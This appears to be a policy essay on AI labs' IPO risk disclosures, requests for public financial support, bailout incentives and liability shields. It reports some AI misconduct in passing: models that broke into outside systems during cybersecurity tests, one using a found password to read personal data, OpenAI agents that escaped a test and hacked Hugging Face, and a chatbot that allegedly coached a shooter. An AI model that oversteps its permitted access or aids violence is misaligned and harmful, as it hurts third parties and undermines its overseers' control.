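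The length of the section is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. A company is harder to sue over a danger it warned investors about, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Most prospectuses contain pages of warnings about things that don't worry anyone at the company.

The incidents Anthropic reports are better evidence of candour, because they are embarrassing and outsiders can check some of the facts. The company disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

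Anthropic had a strong legal reason to include them. A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet on that basis, because the company had warned of security failures in general terms without mentioning a flaw it had found in its Google+ social network. Disclosure rules can therefore make a company reveal safety information it would rather withhold, at least if investors would care about it. OpenAI's confidential draft may contain similar admissions, but the public will not see them until the company prepares to list.

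### What executives say near an offering

Securities law also restricts what a company says outside its prospectus. Until the SEC declares the registration effective, executives who promote the company in ways that stir up interest in its shares may be breaking the law, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Lawyers therefore tell clients to say little during this "quiet period", although ordinary product announcements can continue. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the full text to its prospectus.

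Alarming statements create a different problem. If a chief executive says in a speech that a disaster is likely, but the prospectus calls it a remote possibility, shareholders who later sue can quote the speech as evidence that the company knew more than it told investors. The State of AI, a commentary site, raised this issue before Anthropic published its S-1, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, had spoken publicly about the risk of extinction. It said that playing down the risk might expose Anthropic to more legal risk than admitting it. A company could avoid the conflict by putting the stronger statement in the prospectus or by asking its staff to stop making it.

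The quiet period did not stop Anthropic's leaders from issuing public warnings about AI, though it may have softened those warnings or discouraged others. Days after the confidential filing in June, the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other labs agreed, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

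Critics explain this as "doom marketing". They argue that warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, so speaking out before an IPO could raise the share price. That may be partly true of warnings about what Claude can do. It is a weaker explanation for a proposal to slow down, since Anthropic needs fast growth to pay for the compute it has ordered.

### The prospectus and the founders' own estimates

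Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The S-1 warnings that Nolan and Ortutay quote include neither a probability nor a date like the one in Amodei's September warning. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it presents the company as a normal business as far as possible.

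Mills calls the same warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's judgment, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares the S-1 with the stronger things Anthropic's own people say.

That does not necessarily mean Anthropic misled anyone. Amodei's estimate is a personal judgment about AI in general, and a company would find it hard to defend any exact figure in court. Risk factors are also meant only to warn people that they might lose money. If AI killed everyone, it would not matter which shares an investor had bought, so even a frank estimate of that risk might not affect which shares people buy. The State of AI suggests that lawyers could argue about whether such an estimate belongs in a prospectus.

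Smaller disasters could ruin Anthropic and leave other companies unharmed, and the S-1 is more specific about their financial consequences. It warns that a catastrophic incident could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. It also says that an accident at another lab could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to want safety rules for its competitors, whether or not its executives are afraid of AI.

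## Requests for government financial support

Public money would help a lab that has to pay for compute years before its customers pay for the results. OpenAI has asked the US government for some kinds of help and publicly rejected others. A government can lower a lab's costs, buy its services or provide capital, and each affects the lab's accounts differently.

| Form of support | What the government does | Effect on a lab's accounts |
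|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Repays lenders if the borrower cannot | Lower interest, so a smaller net loss but the same operating result |
| Tax credit | Refunds a share of what a company invests | Less cash spent on a data centre, and lower depreciation later |
| Grant | Pays part of a project's cost | Much the same as a tax credit, but officials choose who gets it |
| Cheap power or land | Charges less than the market price | Lower compute costs and a better operating result |
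| Purchasing | Buys the lab's services | More revenue |
| Shareholding | Buys shares, or receives them free | More cash if it buys them, none if it does not |

Most tax credits do little for a loss-making company, which owes little tax, but the credit OpenAI wanted can be paid in cash. But suppliers such as Oracle own many of the data centres OpenAI uses, so they, rather than OpenAI, would often collect the credit or borrow with the guarantee. In those cases, OpenAI would gain only if the suppliers charged it less.

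A quick connection to the grid is worth more to a lab than cheap electricity. OpenAI planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data centres under its Stargate programme, according to Lehane (2025), a letter to the White House from the company's chief global affairs officer. That is $50 billion per gigawatt. Cutting the price of electricity by one cent per kilowatt-hour would save a one-gigawatt site about $88 million a year. If the finished site had no power, interest at 9% on the $50 billion would cost about $375 million a month. Faster permits and connections also cost the government little.

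### Friar's "backstop"

In Lehane's letter, sent on October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which subsidises chip factories, to AI data centres, AI servers and grid equipment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the credit's rate as 35%. Some reports gave 25%, the rate before Congress raised it that year.

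If all $500 billion of Stargate qualified for the tax credit created by the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, the credit would be worth $175 billion. The actual value would depend on which costs Congress allowed, but even half of $175 billion would exceed the total of the act's grants. Grants make up about a fifth of the act's $280 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025).

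OpenAI also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid parts and producers of materials such as copper and rare earths. It did not ask for loan guarantees for data centres.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* event on November 5, before Bloomberg had reported the letter. She said the company was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support to pay for chips. Asked to clarify, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* considers these remarks quite explicit. Friar said lenders are cautious because nobody knows how long an AI data centre will stay useful, and that a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts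 government guarantee idea* (2025).

That night Friar posted a correction saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that American industrial capacity depends on business and government each playing a part.

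David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, answered the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and "if one fails, others will take its place" (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*). Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, adding, "If we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*). On November 7 unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

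Friar's correction is hard to reconcile with her original words, which describe a loan guarantee and explain what it would do for a borrower. Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter but leaves a good deal out, since a company can decline guarantees for its data centres and still want taxpayers to pay up to 35% of their cost. Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* reports that Altman also acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants.

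Some critics overstated OpenAI's requests. In a letter of November 18 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren told the White House that OpenAI had requested guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres, but the October letter sought those for manufacturers. An earlier OpenAI submission, from March 2025, was better evidence for her claim. It recommended "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, as Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out in January.

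### A guarantee on $100 billion

In a hypothetical example, a lab borrows $100 billion for ten years, pays only interest until the end, and has to offer lenders 9%. With a full federal guarantee, lenders accept 5% because they are in effect lending to the government. If the lab defaults, the data centres and chips securing the loan sell for $40 billion.

| $ billion | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
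|---|---|---|
| Interest each year | 9 | 5 |
| Interest over ten years, if the lab repays | 90 | 50 |
| Lenders' loss of principal in a default | 60 | 0 |
| Taxpayers' loss in the same default | 0 | 60 |

The lab saves $4 billion a year, which belongs to its shareholders. Lenders exchange a high but risky return for a low and safe one, and the risk moves to taxpayers. If each default cost lenders $60 billion, an extra four percentage points of interest would compensate them for a nearly 7% chance of default each year. Taxpayers now bear that average loss of $4 billion a year and get nothing for it unless the government charges a fee, and a fee of four points would cancel the lab's saving.

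A guarantee can still make economic sense if lenders overestimate the risk, or if too few of them can lend such large sums. The government could then charge a fair fee and still leave the lab better off. Friar's point about the uncertain life of data centres might be such an argument, but officials are unlikely to know better than lenders how long a chip will stay useful.

The lab might also use the lower rate to borrow more. At 5%, $9 billion in annual interest supports $180 billion of debt, so the amount at risk would nearly double. Lenders would have little reason to object or to check what the lab was building. If the government guaranteed only 80% of any loss, lenders could still lose $12 billion in the example, which would give them some reason to check.

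### What the labs have received

Direct federal help to the labs appears to have been small so far, and much of it has come through purchasing. *AI giant Anthropic plans to sell shares in US* puts the Defense Department's agreement with Anthropic at $200 million, which is about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar contracts in 2025.

A government can also stop buying from a lab. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Losing federal customers evidently did not threaten its finances, which made it easier to refuse the military.

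Suppliers and power companies have received more government support than the labs. The Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. More than thirty states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption saves $1.8 billion on $30 billion of equipment, and the owner saves again whenever it replaces the chips. Since 2025 companies have also been able to immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment from their federal taxable income, which is worth much more to Alphabet and Meta than to a lab with no taxable profits.

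The largest sums from foreign governments have come through state investment funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. These funds buy shares and expect a return, so the money is not a subsidy. It does give the governments an interest in the labs' success.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed faster development of the electricity grid, quicker social safety-net programmes and a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Anthropic's infrastructure proposals have focused on permits, power lines and the use of federal land. xAI's parent, SpaceX, earns billions of dollars from NASA and the Pentagon, but this is revenue from sales, mostly of launches and satellite services, not support for its AI lab.

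### How the hope of a rescue changes behaviour

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described state-owned firms in socialist economies as having a "soft budget constraint", meaning they could spend more than they earned because they expected the state to cover the difference. This expectation changes a firm's behavior long before it receives any money.

A lab considers borrowing $100 billion to build a data centre that is equally likely to return $160 billion in a year or nothing. The average return is $80 billion, so the project loses $20 billion on average. Lenders would need more than $200 billion back in the good outcome to make up for the bad one, and the lab could not pay that. If the government guarantees the loan at 5% interest, the lab repays $105 billion in the good outcome and keeps $55 billion. In the bad outcome, the lab loses nothing and taxpayers pay $105 billion. On average,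 shareholders gain $27.5 billion from a project that loses money, and taxpayers lose $52.5 billion.

The expectation of a rescue can lower interest rates somewhat even if no law promises one. If the lenders in the earlier example thought there was a 50% chance that the government would repay them, they might accept about 7% interest instead of 9%.

Officials can promise never to help, as Sacks did, but the promise is hard to keep. When a company fails halfway through a project, the money already spent is gone whether or not the government steps in. If finishing a data centre would cost another $40 billion and the result would be worth $50 billion, finishing it looks sensible, even if the total cost is $100 billion and nobody should have started it. Lenders who expect officials to reason this way will give the promise less weight.

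Critics have therefore tried to rule out a rescue in advance. Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a bailout if the boom collapses. On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. A party's pledge does not bind a future government, but breaking it would be embarrassing, so lenders may be a little more careful.

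Investors do not appear to be counting on a government rescue of the labs. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom carry 9% interest, far more than the American government pays to borrow, and investors were reluctant to buy OpenAI's shares in the autumn. This evidence is limited because shareholders can lose everything even in a rescue that repays lenders in full.

### Would a lab's failure force a rescue?

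"Too big to fail" became a common phrase after American regulators saved the bank Continental Illinois in 1984. A bank's depositors can all demand their money at once, and one bank's failure can start runs on others within days. Warren suspects OpenAI of deliberately seeking a similar position by entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government has to intervene.

Unlike a bank, a lab has no depositors. If it could not pay its bills, a bankruptcy court could let it keep operating while it renegotiated its contracts or sold its models and chips. The telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 without a federal rescue, and its network kept running. Customers of a failed lab could also switch to another, often quickly. Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic also suggests that he did not consider that lab indispensable to the country.

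If a lab failed, its shareholders would probably lose most of their money, and lenders, landlords and suppliers that depend on it, such as Oracle, could also lose heavily. The government could limit the harm without saving the lab. When it rescued General Motors in 2009, the factories kept running, but the old shareholders lost nearly everything.

Sacks's argument is weaker if all the labs get into trouble together, because there may be no company left to replace the one that fails. Asad Ramzanali, interviewed in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026), distinguishes a collapse that stays mostly within the AI sector from one that spreads to the whole economy. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that circular deals could spread a downturn to pension funds and life insurers. The Revolving Door Project notes that by the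 third quarter of 2026, the credit-rating agency Fitch ranked an AI market correction among the main short-term risks to financial markets.

In such a crash there would be strong pressure for a rescue, mainly from savers, insurers and banks. A central bank can lend to sound banks, and a government can protect policyholders, while letting an insolvent lab go bankrupt. It is less certain that politicians in a panic would help banks and policyholders without also rescuing the lab.

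National security is another possible reason for the government to support a company financially. In August 2025 it converted grants promised to Intel into a stake of about 10%, although Intel's failure would not have endangered the banks. Intel was the only American-owned company still trying to make the most advanced processors, so the government had no domestic alternative. No single frontier lab is in that position today, but one could be if the others failed or fell far behind.

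### The case for public money

OpenAI's argument centres on competition with China. According to Lehane, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than gas or nuclear plants. But American data centres wait years for power, and new transmission lines would also help factories and households.

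The argument is weaker for a tax credit on the data centres themselves. OpenAI told the White House that essential grid equipment often took more than two years to arrive. Subsidising data centres would increase demand for scarce equipment such as transformers, and some of the money would go to transformer makers and chip companies through higher prices. Helping transformer factories expand, which OpenAI also proposed, would ease the shortage.

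Subsidies also pay for investment that companies would have made anyway. If companies planned to invest $100 billion and a 35% credit led them to invest $120 billion, the government would spend $42 billion to get $20 billion of extra investment. This objection is serious because the largest cloud companies were already investing about $700 billion in 2026, by Ramzanali's count.

Supporters can answer that AI benefits people who never pay for it. In an internal analysis, OpenAI found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. But OpenAI is asking for help, and much of any gain would go to the labs, their customers and their workers, who have reason to pay for the investment themselves. The case for government support is stronger for basic research, training electricians or improving the grid, where an investor can't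 collect most of the benefit. West (2026) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the public already bears the industry's downside through higher prices, lost jobs and economic instability.

Altman has suggested that governments build and own reserves of computing power. CIOL's *Let the market decide* describes these as meant for strategic uses. Taxpayers would keep what they had paid for, and the military would not depend on one company's terms. The industry would also benefit, because chip makers would gain a very large customer and a lab might be paid to run the machines.

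### Shares for the public

If taxpayers take risks for a company, they could ask for part of its profits. Quartz (2026) counted at least ten deals since Trump's return to office in which the government took stakes in private companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that in many cases the government received shares for federal money that originally came without that condition.

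Under most of the proposals for AI labs, by contrast, the company would hand over shares without being paid. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July 2026, worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation then, or roughly $125 for each American. Under OpenAI's plan, the shares would go into a public fund, and other large AI companies would make similar gifts. *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* (The Next Web) reports that a person familiar with the matter denied that Anthropic had discussed a stake with the administration. Trump told *Time* "I might" when asked in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in both companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

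A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) says a company that later increased its share count would have to give up half of the new shares. A lab that raised $10 billion by selling new shares would therefore have to hand over another $10 billion worth. The tax would take no cash, but it would make issuing shares far more expensive for labs that rely on them to raise money and pay staff.

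Sanders's office estimates that the fund could eventually hold $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, partly in direct payments and partly for purposes such as health care, education and housing (Avi-Yonah 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*). On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per person. One expert told Semafor not to expect normal dividends from the labs for a very long time (*Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*). The fund would therefore have to sell shares each year worth more than four times those the public bought in Anthropic's record IPO.

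The Next Web sees OpenAI's 5% proposal as a hedge against a much larger demand. That may explain why the company pressed the idea in July, a month after Sanders announced his bill, but not where the idea came from, since Altman had reportedly been raising versions of it with the administration since early 2025. He may have believed in it, wanted to win favor with the White House, or both. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that some industry leaders think AI would be more popular if every American owned a stake in it.

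Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund a week before it published its S-1. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) places the pledge in the context of growing public hostility to AI. The pledged shares were worth between $54 billion and $75 billion at the IPO price, depending on whether the total includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not issued. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares to the public directly and then promised SpaceX stock to every American child.

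Anthropic has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend", paid to Americans from taxes on the AI sector. Such taxes would reduce Anthropic's own profits, which counts against a purely financial explanation of its politics. However, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses equity sharing and new taxes for a future with unprecedented unemployment, and says the company is less certain about the right answers for that scenario.

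Opponents worry about how owning stakes in AI companies would affect the government. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, used that phrase for Sanders's plan and warned against nationalisation. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* gives the example of federal regulators, who were deciding how quickly data centres could connect to the grid and what share of the upgrade costs their owners should pay. A government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to speed up connections and keep the owners' share low, at other electricity customers' expense.

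On the left, the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports a compulsory stock tax but calls voluntary deals between companies and the president a form of corruption. A company that gives shares to an administration may expect lighter regulation or a contract in return. A tax with uniform terms leaves less to bargain over, though it would also take shares from companies that had not asked the government for anything.

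Fortune (2026) argues that a public stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. That is true if the government pays for the shares. A donated stake gives the lab no cash, but it could make a later bailout more likely. If the government held $42.6 billion of OpenAI's stock and the company ran out of money, refusing a loan could cost the public the whole stake, and voters who had been promised a dividend would notice the loss. Officials might lend to protect the stake, and lenders who expected that would charge OpenAI less interest even before any bailout.

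## Limits on legal liability

A limit on liability shifts a lab's losses to the people its products harm, whereas a loan guarantee shifts them to taxpayers. A legislature can therefore limit liability without spending public money. The limit can be a state law that shields labs from liability, a federal law that overrides state rules, or a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet a published standard.

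### Ways to sue a developer

Most of the law that applies to AI developers predates their products. In a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. If a chatbot helped someone plan an attack, the two sides would dispute whether a careful developer would have blocked the requests and whether the attacker would have carried out the attack without the chatbot.

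Product liability depends less on how the company behaved, because a claimant can win by showing that the product had a defective design or lacked a warning. Lawyers long doubted whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the case settled before a higher court could rule on the question.

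Copyright owners can claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work a company copies, without proving they lost money. State attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection laws, often over misleading statements about safety, and seek a penalty for each violation.

Customers have usually waived some of their legal rights. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, limit claims to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the past year, whichever is greater. People who never used the product have not agreed to those terms, so the largest claims after a disaster would probably come from them.

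This law is hard to apply to AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when software acts alone. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something a person would be prosecuted for.

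### Claims so far

The clearest example of a large payout is a 2025 copyright settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. A jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion, and Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, so a trial could have bankrupted it.

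The main suits against OpenAI are about injuries and deaths. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Florida's attorney general sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly caused harm in an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". Eight more states sued on October 14. Tech Policy Press reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

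OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. In one, the family of a school shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to use a gun and when to strike to kill the most people, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

Nobody yet knows what these cases will cost. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general over young users reduced its operating income by about $10 billion in one quarter. A bill of that size would use up nearly all of the $11 billion that OpenAI had secured in its autumn funding round.

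### Insurers and investors

Insurers have been reluctant to cover such claims. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An insurer can afford one large claim from one customer, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and premiums from unaffected customers might not cover them.

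A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering paying claims out of investors' money. Some of its sources said OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, but another said the amount was much lower. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company it would own. A captive sets money aside but does not pass the risk to anyone else. Shareholders would still lose money after an accident, so they would still have a reason to want the lab to be careful. But victims' compensation would depend on the lab not having spent the money on compute.

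### How much safety a lab would pay for

A company can't pay more than it owns, so once a disaster has used up its assets, further harm costs it nothing. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In a simple version of his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on precautions, *x*, to minimise its total expected cost:

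*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more. The firm pays the smaller of the harm, *H*, and its assets, *A*. The formula applies when the firm must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was.

Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion of harm and a lab has $150 billion, close to the cash, investments and credit Anthropic had available at the end of September. If the lab spends *x* billion dollars on precautions, the chance of disaster is 10% divided by (1 + *x*), so it is 10% with no spending, 5% with $1 billion and 1% with $9 billion. The table shows what the lab would choose if it cared only about its own costs.

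| The most the lab can lose | Precautions, $ billion | Chance of disaster | Average harm, $ billion | Precautions plus average harm, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, the full harm | 9.0 | 1.0% | 10 | 19 |
| $250 billion, after raising $100 billion | 4.0 | 2.0% | 20 | 24 |
| $150 billion, its present assets | 2.9 | 2.6% | 26 | 29 |
| $40 billion, under a statutory cap | 1.0 | 5.0% | 50 | 51 |
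| Nothing, under full immunity | 0 | 10.0% | 100 | 100 |

With $150 billion in assets, the lab stops spending on safety at $2.9 billion. Another $1 billion would reduce the average harm by about $5.3 billion, but it would reduce the lab's own expected payment by only $0.8 billion. A $40 billion liability cap would further weaken the lab's incentive to spend and nearly double the chance of disaster. A cap above $150 billion wouldn't change the lab's choice, because the lab can't pay more than its assets anyway.

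New capital makes the lab more careful if it comes from selling shares and the lab keeps it. Borrowed money has much less effect. If the lab borrowed the extra $100 billion, its lenders would have first claim on that sum, and shareholders would still have only $150 billion to lose. The lenders might insist on more care, unless the government had guaranteed the loan.

The more a lab owns, the more a liability cap is worth to it. In the example, a $40 billion cap reduces the lab's total expected cost from $6.7 billion to $3 billion. After the lab raises $100 billion by selling shares, the same cap reduces the cost from $9 billion to $3 billion. On this reasoning, Alphabet and Anthropic have more to gain from a liability shield than OpenAI does.

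The model leaves out losses that don't go through a court. Anthropic's shares were worth about $2.2 trillion in early December, and a disaster that drove away its customers could destroy most of that value even if nobody sued. This gives its owners a much stronger reason to be careful than if they stood to lose only $150 billion in assets. But customers may not leave after every accident, and the valuation also depends on fast growth, which makes it expensive to delay an AI model's release for more tests.

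### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, came closest of any bill to giving developers full immunity. It applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The disaster also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers qualified if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of compute.

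Such a developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model's test results, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it deployed, but the liability shield did not depend on the developer carrying out that monitoring.

Rather than capping damages, this exempted developers that met the conditions from paying any damages for ordinary carelessness in the worst disasters. A developer whose model helped someone make a weapon could face 99 lawsuits if the weapon injured 99 people, but would owe nothing if it injured 100 and the developer had met the conditions.

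OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations at Anthropic, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which required safety plans and would have made developers liable for certain injuries to children. Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness set a very low bar.

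OpenAI said at the time that the bill would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. It changed its position in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it would contribute to consistent safety standards, and had been silent on the liability provision.

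That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required developers to publish a safety protocol only if they wanted the liability shield. Without the liability clause, the bill contained almost nothing to support. Transformer notes that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

The bill never left committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Munis's experts had expected the bill to fail, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it and may also have gained a reputation for responsibility with the businesses that buy Claude. Still, Anthropic publicly rejected a protection that would have been worth a lot to it.

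Both labs then supported SB 315, a later version of the bill Anthropic had backed, and it became law on July 6. The law requires outside audits of the largest developers, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026) explains that people harmed by AI must still rely on older claims such as negligence and product liability. Anthropic's preferred approach therefore left liability mostly unchanged.

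### Preemption and safe harbours

A federal law that doesn't mention lawsuits can still limit them by overriding state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years but still allow state laws on their deployment. In exchange, frontier developers would have to publish safety information and pay for regular audits. Safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft, and the publication Transformer expected it to stall because leaders in both parties disliked it.

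Most injury claims rest on common law, which state judges have developed case by case. Courts sometimes treat those rules as state requirements that a federal law can displace. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked patients' injury suits. A lab could make a similar argument under a federal law that overrides state rules on AI development, since a claim that it trained a model carelessly is a claim about development. Congress could block that argument by adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims.

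Safe harbours vary in what they protect against. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's safety rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, calls this regulatory arbitrage. The proposal would have spared OpenAI some state regulation but not lawsuits from injured people. SB 3444 used much the same idea to block lawsuits. A developer with a similar protocol could meet the bill's conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

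The White House has moved towards a narrower kind of protection. In October its Super Intelligence Force told labs to report incidents and said it would not tolerate delay. By November it was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A lab that expects a fine for every accident it reports has a reason not to report them. If the protection covers only penalties from regulators, victims can still sue, and the reports may give them evidence.

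### Which lab did Bessent mean?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that the government should not give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He said the labs wanted to slow down together in return for a liability waiver.

Bessent repeated the charge on CNBC six days later. He described labs, or "a sitting employee", warning of a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to relieve them of liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the interview at length. Bessent didn't name a lab either time, but he was probably thinking of Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who works there, had just put the risk of extinction within a decade at no more than 10%, and Dario Amodei had just called for a slowdown.

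The waiver Amodei asked for concerns antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Bracken quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked towards voluntary standards. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support. A waiver for safety talks would protect labs from accusations of collusion, but it would not stop someone injured by Claude from suing Anthropic.

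OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits Bessent's words better, but OpenAI had disavowed the liability shield four months earlier. A lab may have asked for broader immunity in private. Based on the public record, Bessent appears to have mistaken a request about antitrust for one about harm to the public.

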